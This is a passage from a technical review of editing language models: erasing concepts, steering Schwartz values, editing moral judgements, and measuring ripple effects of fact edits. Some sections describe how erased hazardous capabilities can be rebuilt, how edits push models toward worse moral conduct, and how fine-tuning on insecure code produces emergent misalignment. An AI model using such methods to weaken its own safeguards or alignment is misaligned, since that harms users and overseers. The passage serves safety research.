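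The same experiment gives reason not to rely on a single form of question. When the model had to answer in its own words, EMBER slightly raised RMU's accuracy on the erased concepts, from 4% to 8%. On these questions, RMU alone cut accuracy on similar subjects from 79% to 45%, compared with a drop from 92% to 78% on multiple choice. PISCES kept the model from writing the answers but erased so little on multiple-choice questions that Suslik and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

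EMBER changes at most 174 tokens per concept, about 0.14% of Llama's vocabulary. An edited Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry but could no longer identify Harry Potter. The edit does more damage to words strongly linked to the concept. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but got stuck in an endless loop when asked for a romantic film. Erasure methods that don't change the embeddings cause similar failures on such words. The edit also covers only English tokens, so the model may retain the concept in other languages.

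### Rebuilding a capability from harmless pieces

The main objection of Barez and colleagues applies even if every targeted fact is permanently erased. They distinguish knowledge, meaning particular facts, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many facts, often from different fields. For example, a model stripped of all knowledge of a certain kind of security exploit might still reconstruct it from knowledge of how programs work. Preventing this would require removing the basic programming knowledge too, which would make the model useless for ordinary work. Barez and colleagues conclude that erasure is suited to removing specific data, such as personal details, but can't by itself control what a model can do.

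They add that some people often need the same knowledge that others could use to do harm. A security engineer needs to know how attacks work, and a model that has lost this knowledge may miss a vulnerability in the code it writes.

The argument shows that a model could rebuild what it has lost, but Barez and colleagues report no experiments that measure how often it can. That probably depends on the subject. A capable model can work out a programming technique from first principles, but it can't deduce the result of a laboratory experiment it has never read about. Erasure should therefore be harder to undo when the danger comes from facts that people had to discover by trial and error. Li and colleagues also anticipated part of the problem, since many of their questions concern the components of a weapon, and they chose components with mainly offensive uses. To limit the harm to legitimate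 users, they suggest giving the edited model to the public and the original to approved professionals.

Neither reply removes the difficulty. Better reasoning makes reconstruction easier, and the models in these experiments, which have at most 70 billion parameters, reason much less well than the best current models. A model with web access could also look up some of what it lacks. Still, an erasure that forces users to supply missing facts or check doubtful ones hinders people with little expertise. Both groups of researchers treat erasure as one safeguard among several, so they disagree mostly about how much to rely on it.

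The usual tests check for single facts, so they can't show whether a model can combine its remaining knowledge to recover the lost capability. Barez and colleagues want evaluations that test this. After the concept is erased, such an evaluation would give the model a complete task, in a harmless field if necessary, and check whether it can still finish.

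## Changing values and moral judgements

Unlike erasing a concept, editing a value can leave a model's knowledge unchanged while changing which action it recommends. Some researchers strengthen a general value, such as achievement, and measure the effect across many situations. Others edit a single action or moral judgement and check whether the model's answers to other questions change.

### A direction for each of ten values

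Schwartz's ten values are achievement, power, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself), tradition, conformity and security. His theory places them in four larger groups. For example, tradition, conformity and security make up conservation, and universalism and benevolence make up self-transcendence. Values in the same group tend to be compatible, while some pairs from different groups, such as power and universalism, conflict.

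NeVA, Yang and colleagues' method for editing these values, starts with a linear probe for each value. The probes are trained on texts from *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote texts in which somebody acts on a value, then rewrote each one so that the person acts against the value in the same setting. Without this matching, words such as "digital" and "financial" were common in the positive examples for security and rare in the negative ones, so a probe could have learned the topic instead of the value.

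The probe takes the vector $h$ of a text's last token at one layer and computes

$$P = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $P$ is high for texts that express the value, and $w$ then serves as the value's direction in that layer. In Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues edit layers 11 to 26. Probes were less accurate in earlier layers, and edits in the last layers tended to make the text less fluent.

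They also listed the words that each direction makes more likely. For the achievement direction, these included "congratulate" and "perseverance", along with meaningless fragments such as "lesia".

### From a direction to single neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its own fixed vector $v_k$ to the layer's output, multiplied by its activation $m$. (Earlier sections called $v_k$ a value vector, but that kind of value has nothing to do with human values.) NeVA compares each neuron's vector with the probe's direction:

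$$s = \cos(v_k, w)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. NeVA usually keeps the 3% of neurons in each layer with the largest cosines, positive or negative. An aligned neuron has a positive $s$ and an opposed neuron a negative one. As the model runs, NeVA changes the activation of each of these neurons to

$$m_{\text{edit}} = m\,\bigl(1 + \text{sign}(m)\,\text{sign}(s)\,\beta\bigr)$$

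where $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\beta = 0.9$, the rule gives these results:

| Neuron | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | 3.8 |
| Opposed | 2 | 0.2 |
| Aligned | −2 | −0.2 |
| Opposed | −2 | −3.8 |

The last row may look wrong, but an opposed neuron with a negative activation pushes the model towards the value, so NeVA amplifies it. Because $m \cdot \text{sign}(m)$ equals $|m|$, one can also write the rule as

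$$m_{\text{edit}} = m + \beta\,|m|\,\text{sign}(s)$$

Every edited neuron therefore moves the layer's output towards the value in proportion to its current activity, so an inactive neuron has no effect.

NeVA leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the researcher stops applying it, so it is closer to steering than the name "neuron-level editing" suggests. Unlike ordinary steering, it adds a mixture of neuron vectors that varies with the text.

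Yang and colleagues compare NeVA mainly with ConVA, Jin and colleagues' steering method. ConVA uses the same kind of probe but moves the whole activation vector along $w$. It takes the smallest step that raises the probe's probability to a chosen level $P_0$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - w \cdot h - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If the probability is already high enough, ConVA changes nothing.

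Both teams test an edit with 100 questions per value, such as whether Hannah should work towards becoming a partner at her firm instead of moving to a career that excites her. Another model judges whether each answer puts the value first. The table shows the scores for the value of achievement on Llama-3-8B, with $\beta = 0.9$ for NeVA.

| Method | Answers that put achievement first | Fluent answers |
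|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 100% |
| ConVA | 28% | 100% |
| NeVA, 1% of neurons | 33% | 100% |
| NeVA, 3% of neurons | 52% | 98% |
| NeVA, 5% of neurons | 64% | 93% |

NeVA had the highest score on all ten values. When Yang and colleagues edited the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead, the scores stayed close to those of the unedited model, so the choice of neurons matters. The edits reduced general knowledge only slightly, with accuracy on MMLU falling from 65.7% to an average of 64.1% over the ten edits.

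### Value leakage

Yang and colleagues introduced the term value leakage for the strengthening of other values when one value is strengthened. Let $S(M, j)$ be the score of model $M$ on value $j$, $M_0$ the unedited model and $M_i$ the model after an edit that strengthens value $i$. The leakage from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\text{Leak}_{j,i} = \max\bigl(S(M_i, j) - S(M_0, j),\ 0\bigr)$$

This measure ignores any fall in another value. If an edit for power makes a model care less about universalism, the drop doesn't count.

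The normalized leakage ratio divides the leakage by a gain, meaning the rise in a value's score when an edit targets that value. The paper's formula divides by the gain of the edited value $i$, but its text describes dividing by the gain of the other value, $j$. The two versions can give quite different ratios. Suppose an edit for achievement raises achievement by 46 points and power by 12, and an edit for power raises power by 24. The ratio is 12/46, or 0.26, under the formula and 12/24, or 0.50, under the text.

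Over all 90 pairs of values, the ratio averaged 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, which is about 40% lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that NeVA isolates values better when the edits are comparably strong.

However, NeVA was the stronger edit, raising the achievement score by 46 points compared with 22 for ConVA. If those gains were typical, the average ratios would correspond to about 18.5 points of leakage for NeVA and 14.8 for ConVA, so NeVA would leak more in absolute terms. This estimate is rough because the gains differ between values. Yang and colleagues also describe ConVA's gains on some values, such as power and conformity, as limited or even negligible. Dividing leakage by a very small gain produces a very large ratio, so at least part of NeVA's advantage on this measure must come from its stronger effect on the target. A fairer test would compare leakage at equal strength,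 for instance with NeVA restricted to 1% of neurons, where its achievement score is close to ConVA's.

Yang and colleagues' comparison also left out ConVA's gate, a separate classifier that switches the steering on only when a prompt concerns the value. They removed it so that ConVA would act on every prompt, as NeVA does. With the gate, an edit for achievement might have stayed off for many questions about tradition or hedonism, which would have reduced the leakage. The gate also limited the loss of general ability in Jin and colleagues' own experiment with ConVA. On four MMLU subjects, steering without the gate cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 47.6% to 27.2%, while the full method scored 45.5%. Yang and colleagues saw much smaller losses without the gate on newer or larger models.

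NeVA looks better in where its leakage goes. Most of it stayed within the edited value's group, while ConVA's spread across all four of Schwartz's groups.

Yang and colleagues don't expect to remove leakage completely, because related values are correlated in Schwartz's theory itself. They designed NeVA to edit one value at a time and warn that combining several edits may produce unstable interactions. They tested only single replies, so it isn't known whether an edited value lasts through a long conversation.

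### What the value score rewards

An unedited chat model usually answers questions like Hannah's with a list of pros and cons. The judge is instructed to count any such answer as a failure, even when the visible part lists only the pros. This is why the unedited model scores just 6% on achievement, and why an edit can raise the score by making the model take a side.

An edited model's answers may not depend on the value being tested. In all four example questions that Yang and colleagues print, such as whether David should help his friend move or whether Ava should attend a celebrity chef's cooking class, the action that fits the value is the one that the question proposes. A model that had simply become more likely to answer yes would score higher on benevolence, hedonism and probably the other eight values, and the increases in the nine values that the edit didn't target would count as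 leakage.

A general readiness to answer yes could account for part of ConVA's widespread leakage. It fits NeVA less well, since its effect should spread evenly instead of staying within a group. Reversing the order of the two options in each question would show whether it is the cause.

### Which other values ought to move

Schwartz's theory predicts that changing one value will move some others. *Value Portrait* (2025) pushed GPT-4o towards each value in turn and measured the effect on the rest. Pushing it towards power raised achievement by 0.49 points and lowered universalism by 1.10, consistent with the theory. Other pairs of related and opposed values followed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues' measure would still count the rise in achievement as leakage.

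Steering a model toward one value doesn't always change related values as Schwartz's theory predicts. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared methods that strengthened the target value about equally well. Some also shifted related values in line with the theory, while others shifted them unpredictably, a difference that would not have shown up in measurements of the target value alone.

The geometry of the directions explains part of this. If steering adds $\alpha$ times the direction of value $i$, of length one, the input to the probe for value $j$ changes by

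$$\alpha\,\lVert w_j \rVert \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Steering towards one value therefore also strengthens others with similar directions, whether or not the values are related. Jin and colleagues compared the directions in layer 15 of Llama-2-7B and found that values in the same group mostly had similar ones. Some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, also had similar directions, so steering towards one should strengthen the other, although people tend to trade them off.

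*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a similar effect on two axes that describe cultural differences. Steering a model along one axis unintentionally moved it along the other, on average 0.56 to 0.71 times as far. Countries' positions on the two axes also correlate in the World Values Survey, at 0.47, so the model may have learned a real pattern. Even so, a single direction can't be used to move a model along only one axis.

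When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) strengthened two opposed values at once, one tended to dominate rather than the two balancing evenly. For example, conformity dominated hedonism.

An edit could also affect judgements unrelated to Schwartz's values. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar. The models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. Their grammar ratings correlated with human grammar ratings, but also with human moral ratings at about 0.4, so the models tended to rate sentences about bad behaviour as less grammatical. A leakage test with ten values can't detect side effects of this kind.

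### Editing one moral judgement

*CounterMoral* treats a moral judgement like a fact. It splits "Cheating on an exam illustrates dishonesty" into an action, a verb and a judgement, and replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity". The benchmark has more than 1,200 such edits, divided among four ethical theories. Most of the experiments use GPT-2 XL. The table gives the average share of prompts on which the edited model produced the new judgement. LoRA fine-tunes a model with low-rank adapters, which ELM also uses.

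| Method | Original prompt | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63% | 18% | 16% |
| LoRA | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27% |
| In-context editing | 100% | 57% | 81% |

ROME's low score on reworded actions is unsurprising because "bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam". The edit changes how the model completes a particular phrase more than how it judges cheating.

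With every method, the probabilities of judgements about neighbouring actions moved by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. *CounterMoral* describes this test as limited, and GPT-2 XL is a very old model, but the result suggests that one can edit a moral judgement without changing a model's morals in general.

### Behavior Editing

By contrast, a later experiment by Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applies fact-editing methods to moral conduct, which they call Behavior Editing. Some edits change what the model would do in a given situation, and others change its judgement of a given action. Either kind can be intended to make conduct better or worse.

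The BehaviorBench benchmark collects 1,001 scenarios from existing datasets and arranges them in three tiers. The first tests whether a model recognizes everyday social norms. The second tests its judgement in fairly clear cases, such as whether to give teammates credit for a group project or exaggerate one's own part. The third contains dilemmas, such as a family's request that a doctor end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The benchmark labels refusal as the right answer in that case, which many people would dispute, so a high score on this tier shows agreement with the labels, not necessarily better ethics.

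The experiments cover 9 open-weight and 20 proprietary models. The team could edit the proprietary models only through the prompt. The main comparisons of weight edits apply ROME and a form of fine-tuning to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Both methods were highly effective at changing the model's answer in the edited scenario, whether towards good or bad conduct. Editing through the prompt gave mixed results. Proprietary models were much easier to edit towards good conduct than towards bad conduct, and newer ones, such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, resisted the bad edits better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

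More surprisingly, a single edit could raise or lower moral accuracy across many scenarios unrelated to the edited one, depending on the edit's direction. Moral accuracy is how often a model's answers match the labels, and the team measured it on whole datasets. Editing an action worked about as well as editing a judgement.

Editing Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B changed their answers most on questions about justice and virtue, and least on questions about deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. Commonsense morality fell in between. Huang and colleagues don't explain this order.

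*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* found that inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama-3-8B with ROME also raised the model's bias scores for race, religion and sexual orientation, according to the project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*.

### Whether a habit of answering could explain the shift

Huang and colleagues interpret the result as a shift in the model's overall moral alignment. But many of the scenarios end in a choice between A and B, and others require one of a few fixed verdicts. An edit that makes the model answer "A" in one case might make it answer "A" more often in general, without changing its morals.

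The team balanced the labels, so we can work out what such a habit would do. The figures below are invented and assume that A is the right answer to half of the questions and B to the other half.

| Model | Right when the answer is A | Right when the answer is B | Moral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After the edit, always answers A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| After the edit, half of its judgements are random | 70% | 70% | 70% |
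| After the edit, prefers the worse action | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A bias towards answering "A" can lower moral accuracy to 50% but no further. A drop from 90% to 50% is therefore weak evidence of a moral shift, while a drop to 10% would be strong evidence.

Habit can also explain increases, though somewhat less easily. Small models often favour one letter before editing. If a model gets 100% of the A questions and 20% of the B questions right, its moral accuracy is 60%. An edit that pushes it towards "B" might change those figures to 90% and 70%, which would raise its moral accuracy to 80% and look like moral improvement.

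Huang and colleagues chart the accuracies without printing the values, and they don't separate the results by label. But they also report that after ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, accuracy on two tests that require "True" or "False" stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of its original level. This makes a general habit of answering "True" or "False" unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a habit that appears only with moral questions, whose wording resembles that of the edited scenario.

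A letter also can't help with an open question, such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" The proprietary models answered such questions, and the moral accuracy of some still changed. But these models were edited through the prompt, so the edit was still in the model's input when it answered. The result shows that an instruction about one situation can influence answers about others, but it isn't evidence that a change to the weights does the same.

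A habit of giving a particular answer might also explain why the results from BehaviorBench and *CounterMoral* differ. Many scenarios in BehaviorBench share the same few possible answers, so a tendency to give one of them would affect scores throughout the benchmark. In *CounterMoral*, the new answer is a particular word, such as "creativity", that rarely fits another action, so the same tendency would hardly show. The two experiments could therefore have produced much the same kind of edit and measured it differently.

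Three simple checks are necessary: swapping the options, reporting the accuracy for each label, and making a control edit that teaches the model to answer with the same letter on a question without moral content, such as which of two shirts to wear. If the control edit changed moral accuracy as much as the moral edit did, the change would have nothing to do with morality.

### Emergent misalignment

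Fine-tuning provides better evidence that a narrow change can alter a model's conduct broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then also behaved badly when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative control, in which they trained models on nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone can't have caused it, so the apparent intention behind the code must matter.

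One explanation is that the model already has a representation of a bad character, and fine-tuning makes it act more like that character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by looking, before any fine-tuning, for a small set of directions shared by bad behaviour in four unrelated fields. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong evidence because changing the same directions could both prevent the effect and cause it. However, removing them from the weight updates left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%.

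Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on the model representing a bad character. They found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in more similar ways when the two sets of activations overlapped more. Activations from before fine-tuning could also predict how badly the model would later behave on particular questions. The two accounts are compatible, because a shared representation of a bad character is one way for the activations for different prompts to overlap.

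The effect may also be less robust than it first seemed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

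*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of misalignment as still contested. It pairs each harmful training set with a matching harmless one, and measures capability and coherence so that a damaged model isn't mistaken for a malicious one. Behavior Editing would benefit from similar controls.

### One mechanism or two

In both Behavior Editing and emergent misalignment, a narrow change appears to alter a model's conduct in general. The two can also have the same mathematical form. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which spreads to other inputs by overlap, as a ROME edit does. Such a change can affect conduct broadly if it overlaps with many inputs and pushes the model towards bad behaviour on them.

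ROME limits the overlap with ordinary text, while training an adapter on harmful examples has no such protection unless someone adds it, so a ROME edit should spread less. If it does change answers to unrelated moral questions, this may be because those questions share a format, with similar words and endings that produce similar keys. This overlap would be much shallower than a shared representation of a bad character.

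Fine-tuning also gives the model more evidence than a behaviour edit does. It shows the model many examples of harmful conduct, which together suggest what sort of character would produce them. A behaviour edit contains one example, and exaggerating one's part in a group project is a fairly mild offence. An edit could still activate the idea of a bad character, but Huang and colleagues' results don't show that it does.

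No published experiment seems to test for a shared mechanism, although the tools exist. Researchers could make a harmful behaviour edit and measure whether the model's activations move along the directions that drive emergent misalignment. They could then remove those directions and see whether moral accuracy recovers. They could also adapt Betley and colleagues' control by comparing an edit that makes the model claim its teammates' work as its own with one that makes it write the same claim for a dishonest character in a play. If both edits lowered moral accuracy equally, the apparent intention would be irrelevant, and the explanation for emergent misalignment would not apply to these edits.

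## Which other beliefs should change after an edit, and whether they do

If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, Cohen and colleagues expect the language spoken in Rome to change too. It isn't obvious that it should, because the edit doesn't specify how long Rome has been French. Most Romans would still speak Italian if France had annexed the city last year, but they would probably speak French if it had been part of France for centuries.

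A tester scoring the edited model has to choose one of these answers as the right one. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to draw a conclusion, or that the conclusion didn't follow from the edit.

### Why a false statement leaves its consequences open

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, describe the problem in formal logic. They call the old beliefs that stay fixed during an edit the deduction anchor. Let $K$ be all of the model's old beliefs, $E$ the edit, $A$ the anchor, and $B(\cdot)$ everything that follows logically from a set of statements. The beliefs to delete, $D$, and the new set of beliefs, $K'$, are

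$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\bigl((K \setminus D) \cup E\bigr)$$

So the model should drop any belief that contradicts the edit and the anchor taken together, and then accept whatever follows from the rest.

If an edit puts the Space Needle in Paris, the result depends on the anchor. If the anchor contains "Paris is in France", the tower moves to France, but if it contains "The Space Needle is in the United States" instead, Paris moves to the United States. Neither belief contradicts the edit by itself, so a rule that keeps every belief not in direct conflict with the edit keeps both. The tower is then in two countries, which is a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An empty anchor doesn't help, because nothing removes either belief.

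Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that Cohen and colleagues implicitly keep every belief that doesn't directly conflict with the edit, while most other researchers assume an empty anchor. They also prove that both choices fail for any false edit that contradicts some but not all of a model's beliefs.

They also looked for the resulting confusion in real models. They gave models a prompt falsely stating that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of their answers, and those that reasoned better seemed to lose more certainty. In most cases, Llama-2-7B-Chat was more certain when the prompt described an event that brought about the new fact than when it only stated the fact. For example, an account of France annexing Rome would indicate that the city's residents are the same people as before.

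### Belief revision

Philosophers have studied the same problem for decades as belief revision. The classical theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It distinguishes expansion (adding a belief that fits the old ones), contraction (giving up a belief) and revision (adding a belief that may conflict with the old ones). *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that the theory describes an ideal reasoner, whose beliefs include everything that follows from them. Researchers who build working systems often instead use belief bases, which don't have to contain all their consequences. A language model is more like a belief base, since it can store two facts without storing what they jointly imply.

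In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that model editing inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision theory. Under AGM, people should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but philosophers have no agreed way to identify them. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Deciding what should follow from a more drastic edit is even harder. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or there might be a stranger explanation.

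The right conclusion also depends on what the model believed beforehand, so two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors, and may represent what each kind of author would believe. An edit might then change the beliefs it attributes to one kind of author but not to others.

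### Why a concept has more consequences than a fact

These difficulties grow when the edit changes a concept. The ConceptEdit dataset lists about 19 instances per concept, so redefining one concept should change about 19 beliefs about what belongs to it, along with any beliefs that depend on those.

Many consequences of belonging to a category are only probable. In an example from Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The same question arises in TAXI, where an edit turns a cobra into a dog. Dogs aren't venomous, so perhaps the cobra should lose its venom, but its venom is one of the best-known facts about it.

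A redefinition has more predictable consequences if it changes only how the word is used, which is how ConceptEdit interprets it. After "publisher" is redefined, for example, Victoria University Press still brings out books but no longer counts as a publisher.

### A test with an exact answer

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate what a rational reasoner should believe after an edit. They took facts from Wikidata and added dependencies between some of the relations, so that, for example, the school a person attended makes some occupations more likely. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them from scratch. It memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

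A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences supplied the right answers. To predict a person's occupation, it averages over the schools the person may have attended:

$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

Suppose 80% of school A's graduates become producers and 20% become politicians, while for school B the figures are 10% and 90%. If a person has a 90% probability of having attended A and a 10% probability of having attended B, the probability that they are a producer is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 73\%$. An edit that raises the probability of B to 95% lowers this to $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 13.5\%$. The person is now probably a politician, although the edit was only about their school.

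The researchers edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with a rank-one adapter. The table covers the edits that should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as what the person's occupation is.

| Question | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
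| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit changed the target fact and left other subjects alone, but it almost never produced the right change in the dependent fact. A model that kept all its old occupations would also score close to zero, so a score of 1% doesn't necessarily mean the edit damaged anything. The edit also didn't carry over to another form of the new statement. After an edit saying that the writer Grace Stone Coates attended San Salvador University, the model still didn't treat that sentence as true.

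The experiment used one editing method and a tiny model that had not learned to use words such as "not" and "or" properly. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The ideal answer also depends on their decision to give the Bayesian model the correct dependencies instead of having it infer them.

### RippleEdits and the added sibling

RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, tests models trained on ordinary text. The paper reports 5,000 edits, although the three subsets it describes total 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false statements about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions, which the team generated from Wikidata using handwritten rules for 54 relations.

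The questions stay within two steps of the edit's subject or object, because the full set of consequences could be enormous. An edit's severity, the number of facts it affects, tends to be higher for popular subjects. Wikidata has an average of 115 facts about each popular subject in the benchmark and 13 about each random one.

The benchmark has six criteria. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

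| Criterion | What it tests | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Combining the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Reaching the edit from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
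| Subject aliasing | The same subject under another name | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first four criteria concern entailed changes, and the last two check for collateral ones.

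Even this small edit is ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues use the identity of Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should not change. But they also describe a rule that assigns a person their sibling's mother, which here would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. Prince's mother could equally well become Carminowe's, or the two could be half-brothers with the same father.

### Why in-context editing came first

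Cohen and colleagues scored a model only on successful edits and on test questions whose original answers it could give before the edit. The first three columns of figures below give averages over the three subsets for GPT-2 XL. In-context editing produced too few usable edits on that model, so the last column gives its average on GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | In-context editing, GPT-3 |
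|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39% | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Compositionality I | 17% | 38% | 35% | 90% |
| Compositionality II | 14% | 38% | 39% | 82% |
| Relation specificity | 34% | 38% | 39% | 86% |

Model size doesn't explain the whole gap, because in-context editing beat ROME by an average of 29 points when both were used on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On edits to popular subjects, in-context editing scored 57% on logical generalization, compared with 22% for ROME, and 78% on relation specificity, compared with 21%.

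The prompt began with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". Because the new fact is in the prompt, the model can combine it with the question as it would any other text. ROME instead stores the fact under the key for "Prince" and relies on later layers to use it correctly.

Subject aliasing was the easiest criterion, with scores of at least 87% in every setting. The right answer to those questions, and to the Compositionality II questions, is the new object, so a model that says "Carminowe" whenever Prince comes up will get many of them right. *PropMEND* (2025) also warns that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying from the edit. Logical generalization and Compositionality I usually require a different answer, so correct answers there are better evidence of inference.

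When an edited model failed, it usually declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer rather than repeating the old one. Among 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. With in-context editing, it declined in 71% of failures. Declining is also why GPT-3 did worse than the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization. RippleEdits counts "unknown" as an error, but it may be the most reasonable answer when the edit doesn't determine what the answer should be. *EVEDIT*'s benchmark includes questions to which the right answer is "I don't know".

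ROME's average score rose with model size, across models from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. Logical generalization was harder for popular subjects, as one would expect if they have more related facts. On GPT-J, ROME scored 54% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. The two subsets aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the models correctly answered far more of the questions about popular subjects before the edits, so a larger share of those questions entered the test.

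### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of the model that predicts which related facts will change. They use the gradient of an answer's probability, a list that records how much a small increase in each weight would raise that probability. If two facts have similar gradients, they depend on the weights in a similar way. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, each with a question $q$ and an answer $a$, their measure is

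$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\bigr)$$

A little calculus shows why this might work. If training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ times the gradient for $x$, the probability of $y$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\lVert \nabla P_x \rVert\,\lVert \nabla P_y \rVert\,\text{GradSim}(x,y)$$

Similar gradients therefore make the two facts rise together, opposite gradients make one rise as the other falls, and perpendicular gradients leave $y$ nearly unchanged. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes to a few chosen layers, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them. It resembles the overlap formula for rank-one edits, which also predicts spread from similarity inside the model and ignores logical relations between facts.

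The team tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. They measured how often the edited model gave the right related answer and how much the probability of that answer had risen. GradSim correlated positively with these results, at up to 0.85. It showed no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same, so it seems to predict the changes an edit should cause better than its unintended side effects.

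Three kinds of failure help explain the pattern. In the main example, the edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian.

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". The original and the negated sentence had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other.
- Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer was much closer to that of the edit than the gradient for the right answer was.
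- When the researchers edited a bilingual model in Chinese or English and asked about the fact in the other language, the new answer mostly failed to appear. GradSim was close to zero.

The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to low similarity, but its figures show high similarity for negation. An edit can therefore fail to change a belief that it should change, or change one that it shouldn't. Qin and colleagues note that they established a correlation, not a cause.

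*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) replaces the gradients with a comparison of two facts' internal representations, which takes less compute because it needs only one partial run of the model per fact. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, likewise found that edits mostly disturbed facts whose representations were similar to the edited fact's, even ones with no factual link to the edit. They call this collateral damage "ripple effects".

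### Do newer methods spread edits better?

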